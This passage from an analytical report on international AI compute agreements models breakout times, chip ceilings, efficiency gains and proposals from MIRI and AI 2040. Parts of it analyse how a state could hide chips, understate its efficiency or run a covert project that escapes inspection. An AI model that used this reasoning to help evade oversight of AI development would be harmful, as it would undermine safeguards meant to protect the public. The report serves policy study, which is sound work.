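rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the algorithmic efficiency already achieved, E is experiment compute, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A's percentage growth rate is proportional to E's. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons therefore also grow half as fast. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers in the model, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

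OpenAI's own spending forecast has compute growth slowing after about 2028. Under that forecast, the model projects that AI agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

An agreement that froze a country's chip stock would be a more extreme case, because compute would stop growing. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ ÷ β at 0.95, so β is close to 1 if λ is. With β equal to 1 and experiment compute fixed, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. If it starts out growing threefold a year, the first doubling takes 11 months, the second 22 months and the third 44 months. At a steady threefold a year, all three doublings would take less than two years in total.

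The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they had assumed. They didn't test the equation for research. They also estimated that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Their data end in 2025, before the faster progress of 2026.

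The most important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. In the version that includes researchers, labour counts for about two-thirds of research effort and experiment compute for one-third. If AI systems did the work of ten times as many researchers, effort would rise 4.7-fold, while a tenfold cut in experiment compute would only halve it. But AI systems doing research need chips too, so a country with few chips couldn't expand this workforce freely.

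### The starting model and help from AI

A permitted model gives a state a head start because the state can train it further and use it to do research.

Further training of an existing model saves time only in proportion to the effective compute already used to train it. If Country B has a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, it has half the work left and needs 29 days instead of 58. If its model has 10^26 FLOP, it saves only six days. New methods also don't improve training that a lab has already done, so the lab has to use more compute to benefit from them. If a forbidden capability requires a new architecture, the lab might have to start from scratch.

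The saving is much larger if post-training can produce the forbidden capability. DeepSeek's new post-training for V4-Flash probably took no more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Country B's chips could do that much computation in under three hours. Actual training would take days or weeks because reinforcement learning runs in many successive steps. If a permitted model is only one round of post-training below the limit, the country therefore has almost no breakout time, however few chips it has.

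The value of an AI model as a researcher is harder to estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that includes AI systems speeding up AI research. In a later calculation with a modified version, cutting a company's research compute tenfold, equally across experiments, AI researchers and training, slowed its progress about sixfold (80% interval 3.5 to 8). Progress slowed by less than tenfold because the company's methods kept improving even with fewer experiments, and the better methods made up for some of the lost training compute.

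By the same estimate, a twofold slowdown would require a 2.4-fold cut in research compute, and a threefold slowdown would require about a fourfold cut. The sixfold result is more likely to be too low than too high, because the calculation assumes that a company can always keep training its existing model.

### Waiting for better methods

If the forbidden capability requires far more than 10^27 FLOP, a state may do best to wait before starting its final run. Country B's 500,000 chips perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take them 16 years with today's methods, and a run that started later with better methods would overtake it. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and each run keeps the methods it started with, the total time is:

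years waited + C ÷ (compute per year × g^(years waited))

The total time, including any wait for better methods, is shortest when the final training run lasts 1 ÷ ln g years, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. If methods improve threefold a year, that is 11 months. If the run would take less than that with today's methods, the state would finish soonest by starting at once.

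| Effective compute required (FLOP) | No better methods | Tenfold improvement in a decade | Threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 58 days | 58 days | 58 days |
| 10^28 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 10^29 | 16 years | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 10^30 | 158 years | 20 years | 5.6 years |

For scale, Berg and Ho thought an American national project could manage a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

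When a state is waiting for better methods, doubling its chips or its efficiency multiplier shortens the breakout time by a fixed amount instead of halving it. If methods improve threefold a year, doubling the chips saves log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years, or about eight months, whether the total was three years or six. A multiplier of 4 saves 15 months.

### The covert project in "AI 2040"

The most detailed public estimate of a breakout is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China put nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, until 2040.

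In one branch of the scenario, China hides some of its chips. AI Futures Project assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. It expects the covert project to be very slow. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that the project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion.

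A covert project of this size is plausible, since smugglers had probably brought more chips than that into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports alone. But electricity would be a problem. Based on Berg and Ho's figures for a server, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, a tenth of the output of the world's largest nuclear plant. Newer chips would need less, but the project would probably still need several sites.

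The number of hidden chips could also be much higher. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Alexander uses 1.5%, or 3 million, which would finish the 10^27 FLOP run in ten days instead of 58.

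One reader objected that the covert project seemed to need more than ten years to do about one year of work, even though the scenario makes AI research public. AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little of it. The project's progress also depends on how many methods leak to it. This is one reason Plan A relies on more chips instead of better methods for progress, since a covert project can copy published methods but not chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the agreement. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for research, because monitors would notice.

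The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut makes the decade look less strange. A thirtyfold cut is 1.48 tenfold cuts, so extending the estimate gives:

6^1.48 ≈ 14

The project would need about 14 years to match one year of the leading labs' progress, or between six and 22 years using the ends of the 80% interval. Both estimates come from closely related models, so this one doesn't independently confirm the other. The extrapolation also assumes that the relationship between compute and research holds over a wider range than the original calculation covered.

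The result changes if methods leak. Half of 200 million H100-equivalents is 100 million, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If methods improve threefold a year and the project gets all of them, they make up for the shortfall in:

log 200 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.8 years

By then, the project's 500,000 chips could do the work that 100 million did when the agreement began. The answer is very sensitive to the rate of progress and to which shortfall one uses:

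| Yearly improvement in methods available to the project | Years to offset a 30-fold shortfall | Years to offset a 200-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (tenfold in a decade) | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| 1.7-fold | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The thirtyfold column is the better comparison for breakout, because no single lab would have used all 100 million chips. The slowest rate comes from another exchange about the scenario, in which AI Futures Project imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips. That project made its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient over a decade, while the rest of the world had given up making advanced chips. The 1.7-fold rate follows from a sceptical reader's view that regulators couldn't slow progress in methods by more than half.

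These numbers show when the project would reach the labs' old pace of work, not when it would break out. It might still have a year or more of research and training to do after that, though it would have made some progress by then. Methods whose gains grow with scale would help a small project less than assumed here. Another reader doubted that the chips would last, since most AI processors may fail after about five years of use and a covert project couldn't easily replace them. Losing half of them would delay the project by about eight months if its methods improved threefold a year, or by three years if they improved only tenfold in a decade.

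Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about the scenario's covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The claim that a covert project would need more than a decade is reasonable if its researchers must find most methods themselves. With public research and threefold yearly progress in efficiency, five years would be a safer planning figure.

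### Limits set by breakout time

If an agreement's safety depends on breakout time, negotiators could choose the time first and then work out which models and how many chips to allow. A September 2026 proposal, written ahead of an expected meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, recommends this approach and cites the Iran agreement as its precedent. It calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, measured to the point where AI could carry out biological attacks or fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

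The proposal gives two main reasons for wanting more than the one year in the Iran agreement:

- AI progress speeds itself up. Having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state to enrich the other half, but a more capable model helps its developers to build the next one. Going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability may therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%.
- Estimates of AI progress have wide error bars. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year, so that slow-moving governments can react. An estimate of three years that turns out to be one would still be acceptable. An estimate of one year that turns out to be four months would not.

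Negotiators could permit a more capable model in exchange for a lower limit on chips. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The author thinks full self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates, so reaching the target breakout time would probably require developers to destroy the weights of some existing models. Deleting closed models would set everyone back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the proposal estimates are six to eight months behind.

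A threefold margin is sensible, but whether it is wide enough depends on what limits the breakout. Suppose planners estimate three years by assuming the other side's multiplier is 1, but it is actually 4. If a ban on research has kept methods from improving, the true breakout time is nine months. If the state also has twice as many chips as it declared, the time falls to four and a half months, about as bad as the outcome the author wants to avoid. If instead methods are improving threefold a year and planners have already allowed for that, the wrong multiplier shortens the breakout time by 15 months, to 21.

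The target also requires testing how close the permitted models already are to a dangerous capability. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in how close they are if one has had much more reinforcement learning. Without good tests, planners could get the number of chips right and still be wrong about the breakout time.

### Which inputs move the estimate most

The table starts from a forbidden capability that requires 10^29 FLOP, a state with 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, a multiplier of 1 and methods that improve threefold a year. The breakout time is then 3.5 years. Each row changes one input and leaves the others alone:

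| Input | Range | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.26-fold to 10-fold | 10 to 2.0 years |
| Effective compute required | 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP | 1.4 to 5.6 years |
| Chips | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 4.3 to 1.9 years |
| Efficiency multiplier | 1 to 4 | 3.5 to 2.2 years |
| Utilisation | 20% to 50% | 4.1 to 3.3 years |

The yearly improvement in methods has the largest effect because it compounds. It includes what the state's own researchers discover, what they learn from others and how much AI speeds up their work. If AI assistance raised the yearly rate from threefold to tenfold, it would shorten the breakout time by 18 months, more than a fourfold multiplier would.

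The next input is the compute required, which may be the hardest to estimate more accurately because nobody can test how much compute a capability takes without coming close to building it. The table's range, a factor of ten either way, may be too narrow.

Errors in these inputs can also add up. The same capability takes about eight months with 2.8 million chips, a multiplier of 4 and tenfold yearly progress, but almost 14 years with 200,000 chips, a multiplier of 1 and the slowest progress.

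The order changes when the forbidden capability is close. At 10^27 FLOP, the state starts its final run immediately and future methods hardly matter. The length of the run is inversely proportional to the number of chips, their utilisation and the multiplier, so a multiplier of 4 cuts 58 days to two weeks. The largest uncertainty is how much research the state still has to do. The breakout takes 20 months with OpenAI's ratio of research to final training, but two months if the state finished the research before it broke the agreement.

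## Setting national ceilings when efficiency changes

If a country's methods become three times as efficient each year, a national ceiling of one million H100s lets it do as much after one year as three million would have allowed at the start, and as much after two years as nine million would have. Negotiators could ignore this, give the more efficient country fewer chips, lower the ceilings over time, limit tested capability instead of compute, or restrict the research that improves methods.

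### Equal ceilings

The simplest agreement would cap both countries at the same number of chips. Inspectors would only have to count them, and neither government would have to reveal its methods or accept a lower status than the other.

If both countries had the same ceiling, the United States would have to cut far more than China. With a limit of 2 million H100-equivalents, China could keep all the chips on its own territory, while the United States would have to give up about 12 million of its 14 million. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that instead freezes both stocks at their current levels, since that would preserve its eight-to-one disadvantage.

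Equal numbers of chips can also produce unequal capability. If Chinese methods are twice as efficient, China would have twice the effective compute under the same ceiling. That advantage might not last, because methods spread, and American labs may have secret methods that give them the advantage instead. An equal ceiling is therefore reasonable when nobody knows which side it favours, but it doesn't stop either country's effective compute from growing.

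Several proposals set one limit for everyone's models instead of limiting chip stocks. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, gives the example of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. The second figure is the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from 2023, partly allows for efficiency because it defines the chips it covers as those that can be used to build AI above a "Danger Threshold". Better methods would therefore bring weaker chips under the treaty.

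### Ceilings adjusted for efficiency

If the aim is equal effective compute, the more efficient country should get fewer chips:

Country B's ceiling = Country A's ceiling × (A's multiplier ÷ B's multiplier)

Suppose Country A may keep one million H100s. Country B could keep 500,000 if its methods are twice as efficient as Country A's, and 250,000 if they are four times as efficient. In principle this is fairer than an equal ceiling, because both countries would need the same time to reach a forbidden capability.

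Each government would gain by understating its own efficiency and overstating the other's. It could leave its best methods out of declared training runs or use worse data in them, and inspectors could not reliably tell. The rule would also penalize honest reporting, since a country that doubled its efficiency and reported it would lose half its chips.

The present evidence leaves the efficiency figure open to dispute. Chinese labs' methods may be four times as efficient as American ones, or only 0.7 times as efficient if distillation explains much of their performance. Under the formula, China's ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 250,000 to 1.4 million chips. Chinese negotiators would also probably reject an allowance that was reduced because their engineers had done well with few chips.

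Even a correct estimate of the efficiency gap could soon be out of date. If Country B's ceiling is set at 250,000 chips, a quarter of Country A's, because Country B is four times as efficient, and Country A then learns its methods, Country A will have four times as much effective compute as Country B. Country B would want to renegotiate, and Country A would have little reason to agree.

Negotiators would also have to agree on the size of training run at which to compare efficiency. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a method doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions can shift estimates of progress by almost a factor of ten. Most of the progress may come from better data, which labs guard closely.

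Negotiators could avoid measuring efficiency by agreeing on a fixed ratio of chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan resented its lower limit and left the treaty system in 1936. A fixed ratio for chips might last longer if both governments thought it fair, but it would not adjust for changes in efficiency.

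### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. The draft agreement has four main limits:

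| Limit | Level | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | 10^22 FLOP | The lab must submit its code and data in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Connected chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must register them and keep them in a monitored facility |

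Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, they would take a week to reach the monitoring line and two years to reach the ban line. An unregistered cluster is therefore too slow to break the ban in practice, at least with 2025 methods. With methods three times as efficient, it could produce the same result as the two-year run in eight months.

The cluster limit also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes. China's H20s have 96 gigabytes each, so fourteen would exceed the memory limit, while it would take more than 100 to exceed the limit on speed.

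The draft sets no national ceiling, although the United States and China could jointly limit the number of new chips made each year. Countries could keep their existing chips, under monitoring, and use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave the breakout time too short, and that scrapping the chips and the factories could extend it to a decade or more. But they judge that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. The United States would therefore keep its advantage in chips and its faster breakout.

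The training limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used more than three times the compute that the draft allows, and Kimi K3's probably used 10 to 21 times as much. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It expected the agreement to be one or two years away, by which time threefold yearly progress would have made methods three to nine times as efficient.

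### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

A fixed threshold becomes looser as methods improve. The time before a model that is now above the limit can be trained below it is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

For V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with threefold yearly progress:

ban line: log 3.3 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.09 years, or 13 months

monitoring line: log 330 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.3 years

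After a little over five years, a lab could build a model as good as V3 without telling anyone. The danger comes from models stronger than V3, and the same calculation applies to them. One that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would drop below the ban line in a little over six years.

The rate of efficiency progress makes a large difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. Its forecast for the next year is about twentyfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200, and its highest estimate from past data is sixtyfold a year.

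| Yearly improvement | V3's equal falls under the ban line | V3's equal falls under the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (tenfold in a decade) | 5.2 years | 25 years |
| 2-fold | 21 months | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 13 months | 5.3 years |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| 20-fold | 5 months | 1.9 years |
| 60-fold | 3.5 months | 1.4 years |

The fastest rates may not apply to a forbidden capability, because labs can catch up partly by learning from stronger models that already exist.

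An agreement could offset expected progress by lowering its limits on a schedule. If efficiency tripled each year, the ban line would need to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. MIRI's draft has no such schedule. Its technical body proposes changes as needed, and its director can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either could block a lower limit. With a schedule, the limits would fall unless both governments agreed to stop the reductions, which is a safer default when methods are improving.

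Applying the schedule to chips would be much harder. A ceiling of one million H100s would have to fall to 333,000 after a year and 111,000 after two. If chips last about five years, wear would remove only about a fifth of the original stock each year, so governments would have to destroy or switch off most of the rest.

If progress continued at threefold a year, the registration line would fall from sixteen H100s to 0.6 of an H100 after three years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the line would reach home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. A schedule can therefore keep an agreement working for several years, but for decades only if progress slows well below threefold a year.

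### Limits on tested capability

A government worried about biological weapons cares about what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. A limit on tested capability would therefore need no efficiency multiplier. Plan A in *AI 2040* includes such a limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan has the United States and China raise a capability ceiling at the same rate and at the same time, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans.

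MIRI objects that a developer can test a model only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they predict a model's loss, which is hard to translate into particular abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

A common answer is to use compute to decide which models to test. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold to select models for further scrutiny. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty in which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit developers above a threshold and could pause their work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a measure because it is easy to calculate and hard to evade, since a lab that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model. Inspectors can also test a model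 before training ends. MIRI's draft lets them request saved versions of the model during a training run and pause the run if the results look dangerous.

Capability tests could help set a limit on chips, but they can't replace it, because two countries with identical models could still have very different breakout times. If the best permitted model trained with 10^23 FLOP gets better every year, methods must be improving, and the agreement could lower everyone's ceiling accordingly. This would be easier than adjusting the ratio between the countries' ceilings, because negotiators would need only the best result from either side. One country couldn't hide the trend just by understating its own progress.

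### Whether chip limits slow research

Limits on compute would need less adjustment if they also slowed the discovery of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the study Scher cited, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute.

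Both limits are stricter than those in MIRI's draft, which Barnett helped to write. Eight H100s are half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unregistered, and GPT-2's training compute is well below its monitoring threshold. Google's researchers used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in the original transformer experiments, on a machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could repeat them all in 28 hours.

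Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Compute limits might have more effect in future, because research is using more compute. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

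Barnett describes several limitations. The estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and many later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. But researchers with few chips would probably run smaller trials, stop bad ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute. The study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed labs, and some papers gave too little information about their hardware. DeepSeek tends to cite its own work, which accounts for 5 of the 17 innovations from V3. The count also treats every innovation alike, though some save far more compute than others.

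In a review published by Epoch AI, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that the growth of compute may explain much of what looks like steady progress. If so, a cap on training runs would slow measured progress by stopping the gains that come with scale.

These findings are compatible because the transformer took little compute to invent, but only larger runs could show how good it was. A cap would therefore interfere more with testing at full scale than with invention. A state could still enter a breakout with many promising but unproven methods, but it would then need time to find out which ones worked.

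### Restricting research or publishing it

MIRI's draft restricts research directly because its limits on compute could fail in three ways. Steady algorithmic progress would gradually make small clusters dangerous. A single discovery could do so suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of normal progress. A different kind of AI might also need far less compute from the start.

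The draft restricts training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". It also covers training spread over many sites and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would either monitor such research or ban it, and a ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above the monitoring threshold could use only approved techniques.

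The word "dramatically" would cause disputes. Muon halved the compute Moonshot needed in its experiments, which might count as dramatic, but a 20% gain probably wouldn't, even though several such gains add up to a large one. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, a companion draft, avoids this problem with a much wider rule. It restricts improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would include DeepSeek's work on more efficient attention.

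Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they cite precedents such as American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research. But Barnett's results suggest that many useful experiments would fit on hardware too small to register, so enforcement would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. AI could make enforcement harder still, because if it can do much of the research, Scher and colleagues warn, an agreement will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

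Plan A takes the opposite approach to publication. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends making almost all AI research public, including code and training methods, while keeping model weights and some data inside guarded data centres. AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials and company employees would miss. Labs would also have less reason to race for better methods if rivals could see every discovery immediately.

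The disadvantage is that covert projects could read the research too. AI Futures Project gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three levels of secrecy. If those shares apply on a logarithmic scale, a covert project would benefit as follows when methods improve threefold a year:

| Policy | Share that leaks | Yearly improvement from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost everything | 67% | 2.1-fold |
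| Keep researchers inside a secure site but let them come and go | 47% | 1.7-fold |
| Stop researchers from leaving or communicating | 14% | 1.2-fold |

Plan A proposes limiting how fast methods improve and getting most progress from larger training runs, because ideas spread more easily than chips. If this held improvement in methods to tenfold over a decade, publishing almost everything would leak only about a 1.2-fold improvement a year, the same as the strictest secrecy would leak if methods improved threefold a year. Slowing research may therefore protect an agreement as much as keeping it secret, provided that the governments can slow it.

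Both plans therefore try to slow efficiency gains, and they differ most over publication and large training runs. Some readers of *AI 2040* want penalties for sharing new learning methods, because free exchange among researchers has produced much of AI's progress. Penalties would keep discoveries from smaller groups, but might not stabilise an agreement between governments. If Chinese and American inspectors worked in each other's labs, both governments would learn the methods and could use them in secret.

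Publication would hurt the United States more than China, whose labs already publish much of their work. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, notes that it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The most serious objection, which applies to every limit on chips, is that counting data-centre chips would no longer help if someone found a method efficient enough to train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. Publishing such a method would make it available to everyone, and banning the research might only delay its discovery.

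*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier models have been rare. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about several decades, when many more people and AI systems could be looking for such a breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten argues that because chips and algorithms will improve, and stopping that progress entirely might require authoritarian measures, an agreement should finish its work within a few decades. MIRI wants to be able to halt development for decades if necessary, so it has a stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of restricting research.
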